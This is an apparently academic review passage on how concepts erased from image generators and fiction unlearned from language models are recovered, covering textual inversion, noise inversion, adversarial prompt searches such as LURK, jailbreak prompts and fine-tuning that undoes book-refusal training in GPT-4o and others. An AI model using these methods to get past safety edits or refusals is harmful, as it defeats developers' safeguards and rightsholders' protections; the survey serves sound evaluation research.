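*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested Ring-A-Bell on models from which one of ten animals and vehicles, such as cats or airplanes, had been erased. With ordinary prompts, the erased concept still appeared in 26.5% of pictures after ESD and 18.5% after UCE. Ring-A-Bell's prompts raised those rates to 66.7% and 36.9%. After Receler, a method that trains the model against adversarial prompts, the rate was about the same with ordinary prompts (15.0%) as with Ring-A-Bell's (14.8%).

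UnlearnDiffAtk, another widely used attack, requires the erased model's weights. It starts with a picture of the target and calculates how to change the tokens in a prompt so that the erased model better predicts the noise added to that picture. After many small changes, the prompt may make the model generate the target. An attacker could find such a prompt using a downloaded copy of the model, then share it with people who can only enter prompts.

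*TINA+* (2026) sorts five attacks that bring back erased concepts by whether they need the model's weights, and notes that all five depend on the text input. This limits what they can find, because a prompt must consist of real tokens.

### Attacks that choose the text vector

An attacker with the weights can skip the tokens and enter a vector directly. The usual way to find one is textual inversion, which people normally use to teach a generator a new "word" for something like their own dog. The attacker collects some pictures of the target, adds noise to them and adjusts a vector $v$ until the model predicts that noise as well as possible:

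$$v_* = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, v) \rVert^2\right]$$

This is the loss that trained the generator in the first place, but now the weights stay fixed and only the vector changes.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used this attack in the first broad test of erasure. They tried it on seven methods, which were all the ones they knew of for Stable Diffusion as of September 2023. Their attacker has the erased model, knows which method the developer used and can find example pictures online, but can't change the weights. They used 30 pictures for each of ten objects and 25 for each of two celebrities, Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target, in percent:

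| Method | Objects, by name | Objects, by learned vector | Celebrities, by name | Celebrities, by learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Concept ablation | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |
| Negative prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |
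| Average | 9.89 | 57.94 | 8.15 | 67.13 |

The unedited model scored 77.9% for the objects and 90.9% for the celebrities. The averages include two methods that change how the program generates images without changing the weights. When those two are excluded, the attack raises recognition of the objects from 3.5% to 50.0%, so it also works on methods that edit the weights.

Results vary widely between objects. After erasure with UCE, the recovery attempt raised recognition of French horns from 0.4% to 99.4%, as high as in the unedited model. After erasure with Forget-Me-Not, recognition of churches stayed at zero. Pham and colleagues report that the few models that resisted recovery could also produce poor pictures for unrelated prompts.

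They suspect that the seven methods amount to "input filtering", in which the model responds differently to certain inputs but can still draw the target. In the toy version of UCE, for example, an attacker who can enter any vector can choose (0, 0, 1), which still stands for the moustache, cap and overalls.

The learned vectors also produced the target concept in the unedited model. Pham and colleagues take this as further evidence that erasure only moves a concept to a different input. A simpler explanation may be that the edit failed to block vectors that already produced the concept.

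Textual inversion may also be able to make a model draw things it never learned, in which case recovering a concept would not show that it had survived erasure. The nudity results give some reason to worry about this, because the attack did more than restore the model's earlier behaviour. A detector counted about 100 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 26 after erasure and 171 with the learned vectors.

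Pham and colleagues used four film characters to test whether textual inversion depends on what a model has already learned. Sonic and Miles Morales, a version of Spider-Man, appear many times in LAION-5B, a public collection of web images. Gwen Stacy appears rarely, and a search for Spiderman 2099 found nothing. On an unedited model, textual inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099 than for the other two. It also worked worse for the digit zero on a small model that the researchers had trained without zeros. These results support using the attack to test what a model has learned, but they consist of sample pictures, and the attack may still have some success with unfamiliar content.

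The attack is weaker without access to the erased weights. When Weng and colleagues learned vectors on the erased models, the target appeared in 91.1% of pictures after ESD, 90.4% after UCE and 56.0% after Receler. When they learned the vectors on the original model and used them in the erased ones, the figures fell to 41.2%, 35.7% and 12.4%. Adding slight noise to the example pictures before learning the vectors raised the figure to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE. Keeping the edited weights private therefore gives only partial protection if the original model is public and the service accepts custom vectors.

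### Attacks that choose the starting noise

A generator can draw without adding any randomness after the first step, so that the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. Write an unfinished picture as $z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$, where $a_t$ shrinks as the share of noise grows. The usual deterministic sampler, DDIM, uses the network's noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ to estimate the finished picture, then mixes back slightly less noise:

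$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\left(\frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{a_t}}\right) + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta$$

Replacing $t-1$ with $t+1$ runs the process backwards, which is called inversion. An attacker starts with a picture of Mario and works back to noise from which the model will redraw roughly the same picture. People routinely use inversion to edit photographs.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) tested image generators altered by nine erasure methods. The erased concepts were nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects. For every combination of method and concept tested, there was starting noise from which the altered model reproduced the target pictures closely on average.

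They also tested whether this noise was unusual, since a model that could produce a church only from bizarre noise might count as having forgotten churches. They measured how far the noise for erased pictures was from ordinary random noise, and divided that by the distance for the noise behind ordinary photographs. A value of 1 means that the noise for erased pictures is no more unusual than the noise for photographs. The highest value was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many values were close to those of the unedited model. For each of a few pictures, they also looked for ten quite different noise inputs that would produce it, and found ten every time.

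However, the starting noise in these models has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture. That is enough to hold the whole picture, so the model may be reproducing what the attacker put in. Rusanovsky and colleagues tested this by cutting a photograph of a church into small squares and shuffling them. A model modified to erase the concept of churches reproduced the shuffled picture too, and when they put the squares back in order, the result still matched the word "church" fairly well.

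They reply that the shuffled picture needed less likely noise and was reproduced less accurately. This supports their case, but shuffled squares are harder to reproduce than any natural photograph. A better control would be clear photographs of something the model had never trained on. Until someone runs that test, inversion is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than a successful prompt, because a prompt contains no picture.

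Weng and colleagues found the same weakness with their ten objects. With an empty prompt and noise from the erased model, the target appeared in 92.9% of pictures after ESD, 94.9% after UCE and 94.4% after Receler. Receler's training against adversarial prompts made no difference here. Typing the target's name lowered these rates, but they stayed above 50%. This would be expected if erasure is tied to the name, because an empty prompt would not trigger it.

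*TINA* (2026) builds an attack on this idea, using an empty prompt both to find the noise and to draw from it. Weng and colleagues propose a defence that, during drawing, finds the part of the unfinished picture that matches the target and replaces that part with fresh noise. With this defence, the target appeared in 35.1% of pictures after ESD, 42.2% after Receler and 54.4% after UCE. Like a negative prompt, though, the defence doesn't change the weights.

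An erased concept can reappear without an attack. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) points out that a prompt that looks safe in a first test can still produce the concept from another ordinary random seed. It proposes concentrating further training on the seeds that still produce the concept.

### Testing for avoidance and destruction

The attacks so far come from studies that used different models and targets, but Lu, Kriplani and colleagues ran several kinds of attack on the same set of models. They wanted to find out which erasure methods destroy a concept and which only make the model avoid it. A concept the model only avoids should return when something other than the prompt guides the image, but a destroyed one should not.

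Their targets were ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, and three art styles, but no characters. Besides the methods covered earlier, they included RECE and STEREO. RECE repeats an edit like UCE's, each time removing vectors that would bring the concept back. STEREO first searches for prompts that defeat the erasure, then fine-tunes the model to resist them.

They used four kinds of probe:

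- **Searching for an input.** They used textual inversion, with 100 pictures per concept, and UnlearnDiffAtk.
- **Giving visual context.** In one test, the original model drew the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finished the picture. In another, the erased model filled in a blank square in the middle of a picture of the target.
- **Adding noise while drawing.** After each step, the program added extra random noise, which lets the picture wander into areas the model would otherwise avoid. They tried 24 settings per prompt and kept the picture that best matched the target.
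- **Following the erasure as it happens.** They increased the strength of each edit gradually and measured how the pictures changed.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the target. The last column gives the same percentage for concepts the model should have kept, so a high number is good in that column.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Extra noise | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
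|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |

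The erasure methods perform similarly on ordinary prompts but differ clearly under textual inversion, which raises recognition from 4.4% to 71.2% after UCE but only from 0.0% to 6.3% after STEREO.

Testing an erasure method against only one attack can miss its weaknesses. With RECE, UnlearnDiffAtk brings the target back in 7.2% of pictures, nearly as few as with gradient ascent, but textual inversion brings it back in 58.2%. STEREO appears robust to other attacks, but its rate rises to 21.2% when the original model runs the first ten steps of image generation.

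The original model's unfinished pictures aren't enough by themselves to produce a recognisable target, though they may already contain some of it, as with inversion. The gradient ascent model received the same unfinished pictures and produced a recognisable target only 3.2% of the time. General damage to the model can't fully explain this, because it still drew unrelated concepts recognisably about half the time. A model like UCE's must therefore contribute much of what makes the finished picture recognisable.

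The test with the blank square is less informative. The square covers about a fifth of the picture and the classifier also uses the rest, so every method scores between 62% and 69%. Lu and colleagues also measured how well the filled-in square alone matched the target. STEREO had the lowest match, as expected, but ESD-u's was slightly lower than gradient ascent's. That last result doesn't fit a neat division between avoidance and destruction, and Lu and colleagues say the division isn't absolute.

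Extra noise sometimes recovered a target when both searches had failed, including a church after gradient ascent and STEREO. Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that noise gives a model some chance of producing an erased concept. They assume that the model has kept traces of the concept, which the probe is meant to test, and they don't estimate how large the chance is. Common samplers, which add some randomness as they draw, already weaken erasure. Replacing the deterministic sampler with a standard random one raised recognition from close to zero to 13% for ESD-u, 17% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x.

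As the edits grew stronger, images from models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors moved away from the original concept at a fairly steady rate, while the change with ESD levelled off. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that ESD shifts the output for a prompt toward what the model produces without one, after which a stronger edit changes little.

### Why robust erasure damages other concepts

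STEREO resists attempts to bring back erased concepts, but its model drew unrelated concepts recognisably only 52.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% for UCE. Gradient ascent also resists these attempts but makes the model worse at drawing unrelated concepts.

The toy example suggests why. To stop an attacker from using (0, 0, 1), the developer has to change what the model does with the moustache, cap and overalls, as well as with Mario's name. This also makes the model worse at drawing other people and characters with those features. Each way of producing Mario that the developer blocks probably relies on something the model also uses for other pictures. UCE does so little damage because it leaves most of these ways unblocked.

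The trade-off between preventing recovery and preserving unrelated concepts varies with the method and its settings. Task vectors resisted textual inversion as well as STEREO did, with a recovery rate of 6.2%, and scored 60.4% on unrelated concepts. ESD-u had half the recovery rate of ESD-x and scored less than a percentage point lower on unrelated concepts. Lu and colleagues trained ESD for 200 steps, whereas its developers used 1,000, and a longer run might have erased the target concepts more thoroughly but done more damage to others.

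The unrelated concepts were the other twelve on the list, so after erasing churches, the researchers checked concepts such as golf balls and parachutes. Erasure would probably do more damage to concepts closely related to the target, such as Luigi when the target is Mario.

### Attacks that change the weights

Pham, Marshall and colleagues didn't let their attacker change the model's weights because that would make the task trivial. Anyone with enough pictures of Mario can fine-tune the model on them until it draws him again. Bringing him back this way is also weak evidence about whether the erasure worked, since fine-tuning can teach a model a character it has never seen.

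A concept's return is more revealing when it follows training on something else. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found that such training can bring concepts back by accident. They erased concepts from two versions of Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the models on seemingly unrelated pictures, and some of the erased concepts came back. Because the new pictures didn't show those concepts, the models must have kept much of what they needed to draw them.

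An attacker can deliberately revive an erased concept by fine-tuning the model on other concepts. According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), George and colleagues did this with every erasure method they examined. They started with concepts close in meaning to the erased one and moved to more distant ones, checking at each stage whether the erased concept had returned. For Mario, this might mean training first on other cartoon plumbers and later on landscapes.

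A likely reason is that erasure moves the weights only a short distance. Training on new pictures moves the same weights again, and nothing in the new loss penalises changes that undo the erasure. Many ordinary developers download a model and fine-tune it for their own purposes, so they could bring Mario back without knowing that anyone had removed him.

### Finding out what a developer erased

All these attacks require the attacker to know what to look for, so a developer might try to prevent them by keeping the list of erased concepts secret. But *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed that an attacker can often work out the list by comparing the edited weights with the original ones.

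The toy example shows the principle. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives the change $\Delta W$, and multiplying its transpose by $\Delta W$ shows which inputs the change affects:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \Delta W^T \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only the first direction, which is Mario's name, has a nonzero entry. An edit precise enough to leave everything else unchanged therefore reveals its target.

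In a real model, the changes are spread over many layers and affect many words. Deng and colleagues' program, TRACER, combines them and then scores a set of candidate words $S$ by how much of the change it accounts for:

$$\phi(S) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(P_S\,G\,P_S)}{\mathrm{tr}(G)}$$

Here $P_S$ keeps only the part of the change that lies along the candidates' vectors. In the toy example, the score is 1 for "Mario" and 0 for "plumber". The program adds the best candidate, looks for the word that best explains the rest of the change, and repeats. To estimate how many concepts the developer erased, it looks for the point where the best remaining candidate no longer stands out.

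On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER identified the exact list of erased objects in every test of UCE, whether the list had one object or twenty. With ESD, it was always right for one or three objects and right 94% of the time for five. It also identified everything that STEREO had erased, so an edit that resists recovery can still reveal its target. Comparing pictures from before and after the edit worked much less well. When ESD had erased five objects, this approach found only 16.2% of them, even though the researchers gave it the number of erased objects.

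Characters' names often have more than one word, which makes them harder to find if they aren't already among the candidates. Deng and colleagues describe an extension that builds phrases of up to three words, but they warn that it may stop at a shorter phrase.

TRACER needs the original model, and anyone who has that can already generate whatever the developer erased. The list of erased concepts can still be sensitive. For example, if a developer has erased several private individuals at their request, the original model doesn't show which people were erased, but comparing it with the edited model might.

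### Attacks on erased characters

Few of these experiments provide direct evidence about characters. Pham, Marshall and colleagues erased objects, styles, celebrities and nudity, and used Sonic and the Spider-Man characters only to check the attack. Rusanovsky and colleagues used nudity, one painter and four objects. Weng and colleagues used only objects, and Lu and colleagues used objects and styles. TRACER's main results are also for objects.

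Gong and colleagues did attack an erased character, Snoopy, when they tested their own method, GRACE. They used Ring-A-Bell and a stronger attack called Adversarial Search, which looks for text vectors instead of prompts. Their measure was the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches a piece of text. A lower score means that less of Snoopy seems to remain. The first column comes from a separate test without an attack:

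| Method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | Adversarial Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.32 | 28.66 | 27.84 |
| ESD | 25.44 | 22.44 | 23.16 |
| MACE | 23.50 | 23.50 | 24.37 |
| Co-Erasing | 23.19 | 23.19 | 24.28 |
| SPEED | 20.90 | 23.67 | 24.83 |
| SPM | 19.38 | 23.85 | 23.96 |
| GRACE | 20.07 | 21.65 | 23.07 |

(Co-Erasing, SPEED and SPM are other recent erasure methods.)

Adversarial Search raised the scores of five of the six methods, but none of them reached the original model's level. ESD scored lower under both attacks than without one, so either the attacks made Snoopy less recognisable or the tests with and without attacks used different prompts. MACE and Co-Erasing each have the same score, to two decimal places, with and without Ring-A-Bell. Separate sets of pictures would rarely match that closely, so the two sets of scores may not be independent.

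Even if the numbers were consistent, a CLIP score wouldn't show whether Snoopy had come back, because a white cartoon dog that nobody would mistake for him might still match his name fairly well. Gong and colleagues reported recognition rates for the singer Ariana Grande. After erasure with GRACE, a classifier recognised her in 2% of pictures made with Ring-A-Bell and 36% of those made with Adversarial Search. After erasure with ESD, the figures were 12.5% and 65%. Snoopy might follow the same pattern, since he also has a distinctive and consistent appearance, but the published scores can't confirm it.

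Newer work has started to include characters in its tests. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses ten, including Pikachu, Elsa and SpongeBob. Some of its prompts describe a character without the name, such as a request for a famous mouse from an old American animation. The paper then uses a model that reads images to answer whether the picture shows the named character. He et al. found that GPT-4V was less accurate when the question included the name. The final score also averages several types of prompt, so a method could do well overall and still fail often on descriptions.

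Even a recognition rate would not settle what a recovered character proves. Alkhatib and colleagues also got CommonCanvas, the generator trained only on Creative Commons photographs, to draw Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man, using short prompts such as "Spider Man" and no attack. Recovering Spider-Man from an edited model therefore shows that the model can still draw him, which is what a studio would object to, but not that the studio's own pictures left a trace in its weights, since the model could have learned him from freely licensed photographs.

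## How erased fiction is brought back in language models

The unlearned model from *Who's Harry Potter?* has had more outside scrutiny than most because Eldan and Russinovich published its weights, which let anyone question it, examine its internal values or train it further.

### Ten questions for the published model

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, ran the model on a 2019 iMac and typed ten prompts. The prompts used words and ideas associated with the Harry Potter novels, such as "muggle", "mudblood" and a boy who lived under the stairs, but none named Harry Potter.

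Two answers mentioned Harry Potter. One defined a muggle as "a term used in the Harry Potter book series by Terry Pratchett", and the other credited the series to Michael Scott. Two more came close. One mentioned a "harry harris series" by the novelist Jasper Fforde, and the other a video-game villain called Voldemar Grunther. The question about muggles produced Harry Harris on one attempt and Harry Potter on the next, so trying a prompt only once can miss what a model can produce.

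Eldan and Russinovich wrote that they had effectively erased the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter content, and a single clear answer is enough to show that this claim was too strong. But ten prompts can't show how often the model leaks. Even if they were a random sample of what people ask, two successes in ten would fit a true rate from about 3% to 56%. Shostack also didn't ask the original Llama-2 the same questions, so the wrong authors may be a sign of partial forgetting or just the kind of mistake a small model makes anyway.

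### Eight tests of the same model

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the unlearned model with the original much more thoroughly. They began with Familiarity, the score Eldan and Russinovich used for how much a model's completions reveal about the novels. The unlearned model scored about 0.09, 77% below the original. Eldan and Russinovich reported a larger drop, perhaps because they checked the final completions by hand, while Lynch and colleagues relied on GPT-4.

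Lynch and colleagues also show how the points become a score, which is an average that counts a completion with a detail unique to the novels as 1, not 5. If Eldan and Russinovich calculated theirs the same way, the original model's 0.290 could represent up to 87 such completions instead of 17 or 18, and their prompts would have tested its memory better than the points in their paper suggest.

Four of the eight tests changed only the prompt:

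- **Other languages.** GPT-4 translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. Both models scored much lower than in English, and the unlearned model still scored below the original. This suggests that the forgetting carried over to other languages, but Llama-2 was too weak in them for a good test.
- **Jailbreak prompts.** These are prompts that try to get around a model's training. One told the model that it knew everything about Harry Potter. In the other, the user was forgetting the books that a grandmother used to read aloud and needed help. The unlearned model's Familiarity rose modestly.
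- **Cues in the prompt.** The researchers added either the opening lines of the first novel or a summary of the series. Familiarity rose again. The summaries name Hermione, Hogwarts and Voldemort, so the model may have copied some of what it wrote.
- **Instructions to forget.** The researchers told both models to act as if they knew nothing about the series. In one version, the user wanted to hide the model's knowledge from copyright lawyers. This lowered the original model's score, though not to the level of the unlearned model, whose own score barely changed.

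In another test, they fine-tuned the original and unlearned models on excerpts from the first three novels, using either 800 sentences (about 1% of the series) or 8,000 (about 10%). After 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model's Familiarity score was close to the original model's score before fine-tuning. The original model's score also rose and remained higher.

The unlearned model had lower Familiarity than the original in all these comparisons. Eldan and Russinovich's method therefore did more than block a few prompts, and it worked better than a simple instruction.

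The unlearning also had side effects. The researchers measured Familiarity with five related subjects: English mythology, *Dungeons & Dragons*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and the making of the Harry Potter films. It fell in four of them, including mythology and the films. Eldan and Russinovich had tested only general abilities. A copyright owner might welcome the loss of knowledge about the films, but removing knowledge of English mythology was not a goal of the unlearning.

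### How the choice of test changed the result

For the remaining two tests, Lynch and colleagues replaced Familiarity with 1,239 trivia questions about the novels, written by GPT-4. The models answered either in a sentence or by choosing between two options. The two-option questions came in an easy and a hard version. For a question about the name of Harry's owl, the wrong answer was "Garfield" in the easy version and "Errol", another owl from the novels, in the hard one.

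On the two-option questions, the unlearned model did almost as well as the original. On the short-answer questions, it did slightly better.

They also trained probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's internal values. On the easy questions, the probes worked equally well on both models and were more accurate than the original model's own answers. On the hard questions, they did somewhat worse on the unlearned model. A second kind of probe, trained without the right answers, gave inconsistent results on the hard questions for both models.

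Eldan and Russinovich trained the model to avoid words such as "Hogwarts", and Familiarity mostly counts such words. Lynch and colleagues suspect that this made the Familiarity score especially favourable to the method. The trivia questions have two options, and the model can answer by writing only "A" or "B", so avoiding those words doesn't lower its trivia score. The model seemed to have forgotten most of the novels when tested with Familiarity alone, but the trivia results suggested that it had forgotten almost nothing.

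Avoiding certain words can't explain the short-answer result, because the model had to write "Hedwig" to name the owl correctly. The training may have changed how the model continues a story much more than how it answers a question.

The trivia scores also have a weakness, since a model that had never seen the novels could still guess that Harry's owl isn't called Garfield. Scores from such a model, for comparison, would make the results on the easy questions more informative. The short answers are better evidence because a model is unlikely to guess "Hedwig" by chance.

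### Automated searches for prompts

The jailbreak prompts were the work of people, but a program can search for better ones. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* introduced LURK, which adds a string of tokens to a question and keeps changing them until the model's answer contains a reference to the novels that wasn't in the question. To and Le, who developed it, used Eldan and Russinovich's method on several models. The table shows the percentage of 250 prompts that produced such a reference:

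| Model | Original | Unlearned | Unlearned, with LURK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.7 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7 | 15.5 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6 | 22.7 | 67.3 |

Eldan and Russinovich's method held up fairly well on Llama-2-7B, the model they developed it for, but much worse on the other two models. Task vectors did even worse on Llama-2-13B, where LURK raised the rate from 29.1% to 79.7%.

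LURK may exaggerate how much the models remember. Its search favours tokens that make the model begin with a set phrase, and To and Le's example is "Let's meet a famous wizard! Harry Potter is". The attack may therefore supply the name. To and Le also didn't run LURK on the original models, so the table can't show how much of the final column is due to the attack.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that long optimised prompts in general might add information that the model lacks. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, enough to store the answers to 750 four-option questions.

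One way to limit this is to ask how short a prompt can be. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) divides the length of a text $y$ by the length of the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes the model produce it exactly:

$$\mathrm{ACR}(y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

If a five-token prompt is enough to produce a 20-token sentence, the ratio is 4. A prompt that short is unlikely to contain the whole sentence, so the model must be supplying much of it. By this measure, the unlearned Llama-2 still had nearly as much Harry Potter text memorised as the original. In a separate test, adversarial prompts designed without knowledge of the answers drew 57% of the correct responses from the original model and 50% from the unlearned one.

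### Teaching the answers and uncovering them

Fine-tuning can add far more information than a prompt can. If an unlearned model names Harry's best friends after training on a page that names them, the training may have taught it the answer. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to Lynch and colleagues' fine-tuning test in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, because the first three novels directly answer some of the test prompts.

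The alternative is to train on some facts and test on others. A researcher could retrain the unlearned model on the name of Harry's owl and his position on the Quidditch team, then ask who teaches Potions. Neither fact reveals the answer, Snape. If the model now answers correctly, the information was probably still in the weights, and the retraining only removed whatever kept it from appearing.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels and on discussions of them, then used Eldan and Russinovich's method to make it forget the same text. Next, they removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the text and briefly retrained the model on a sample of the rest. The model gave the name of the character who fights for the rights of house-elves as "Emily" before this retraining and "Hermione Granger" afterwards. After light unlearning, the retraining recovered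 her name in more than 70% of tests, but longer unlearning made recovery harder.

The researchers used a simpler experiment to study why a missing name can return. They trained a model to memorise lists of common first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it forget the lists. They retrained it only on text that stopped at "Anthony", but "Mark" also became more likely. When the pair had appeared seven times in the lists, the model produced it in every test after 17 steps of retraining. It did so in 23% of tests when the pair had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but left the link between them. Harry and Hermione often appear together, so retraining a model on text about Harry may bring back Hermione's name in the same way.

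The extra training may not need to be about the novels. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* re-examines an earlier benchmark in which text closer to the forgotten subject restored more of it. In that benchmark, the larger sets of text also received more training steps. When the number of steps was equal, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much of the Harry Potter answers as descriptions of Harry did.

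Filler text can't teach a model about Harry Potter, so this result suggests that the knowledge was still there, though the score may overstate how much the model remembered. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the original model's answer. Gradient ascent, one of the methods tested, can reduce a model to gibberish, and a model that then recovers its ordinary English would gain some points without remembering anything about the novels.

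### How much comes back, and from where

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned the idea of training on some facts and testing on others into a standard procedure. They split the forgotten facts into a training part, $T$, and a test part, $V$, and choose facts that don't help anyone guess one another. They then train both the unlearned model and the original on $T$ and compare their accuracy on $V$:

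$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on } V}{\text{accuracy of the original model on } V}$$

If the unlearned model gets 81% of the test questions right and the original gets 90%, the recovery rate is 90%.

The facts tested included the dates of historical events, general exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects, but no fiction. The model had learned all of them in its original training. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, as long as the method had done little damage to the model's other knowledge.

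Their fourth set was invented people's birthdays, which the model learned only through fine-tuning. For this set, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so the model may have recovered very little. Deeb and Roger suggest that fine-tuning may store facts more superficially, which would make them easier to remove.

Many experiments with fiction begin by fine-tuning a model on the text that will later be removed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, notes that *TOFU* and *MUSE* both do this. It adds that models tend to lose recently learned material when they train on anything else, so some of the forgetting may not be due to the unlearning method. The Hermione experiment starts the same way, although Llama-2's original training had also covered her. Eldan and Russinovich's published model is a more realistic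 case, since they removed material that Llama-2 had learned in its original training.

A high recovery rate is convincing only if the training facts don't help the model answer questions about the test facts. Feng and colleagues found that training facts can help even when they are about invented people. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of the fictional authors in *TOFU*, and its accuracy on questions about the others rose significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before these fictional authors were created, so it couldn't have remembered them and must have learned patterns that made the right answers easier to pick.

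Harry Potter trivia would have similar problems. A model that relearns Ron's surname can work out his sister's, and one that learns a few spells can guess that other spells sound like Latin. Researchers can control for this by giving the same training to a model that has never learned the material. Deeb and Roger did this with the birthdays, and that model reached only 31.2%. ICLM-7B could be the comparison model for Harry Potter.

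Recovery tests can also underestimate what remains. Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually took fewer examples when the examples were in the same format as the text used for unlearning. An attacker who guesses the wrong format might therefore recover little, even if the model retains much of the erased material.

Deeb and Roger checked whether their procedure could detect knowledge they knew was still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn the birthdays. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and training on some of the birthdays brought it back to 83% on the others.

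### Recovering books by training on a different author

The clearest evidence that training can bring back fiction comes from models whose developers had suppressed it without using an unlearning method. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all of which refuse to write out long passages of copyrighted books. They fine-tuned the models to turn plot summaries into full text, using only novels by Haruki Murakami, and then gave them summaries of books by 32 other authors.

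Researchers measured the share of each book's words that a model reproduced in runs of at least five words, across 100 attempts per excerpt. GPT-4o averaged about 7% across the test books before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it reached 91.9% on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Many matches were short, and in a typical book only a small part of the matched text came from runs of more than 50 words. But runs that long covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, which chance can't explain.

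Murakami's novels don't contain the text of *Coraline*, so the fine-tuning can't have taught it. To find out what mattered about the training text, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Virginia Woolf's novels and with computer-written stories, and tested both models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's, while the computer-written stories recovered almost no long passages. The researchers' explanation is that the models' original training almost certainly included Woolf's novels, and that fine-tuning on such text reactivates what the models memorised alongside it.

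Llama-3.1-405B shows the process more directly, because Meta published it both before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The first version covered up to 92.0% of a test book, while the assistant covered between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning the assistant on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so the assistant training had suppressed the books without removing them.

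An unlearning method might work better on the same books, since assistant training isn't designed to delete anything. Still, the result shows that a recovery attack doesn't require a copy of the book, or even another book by the same author. Somebody fine-tuning a writing assistant for ordinary reasons could bring the text back by accident.

### Whether newer methods resist relearning

Relearning was still a problem for leading methods in May 2026, when *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) described its causes as poorly understood. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared many methods and found that training on text related to the forgotten material undid more of the unlearning than training on unrelated tasks did.

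One simple improvement is to vary the wording of the forget set. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, unlearning had mostly suppressed the form of sentences about the invented authors in *TOFU*. Training on similar questions about other authors restored that form, and the forgotten names came back with it. When GPT-4o first reworded the forget set's questions in many ways, 50 steps of unlearning were enough to prevent any of the names from returning. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to know. However, these facts had been learned through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove.

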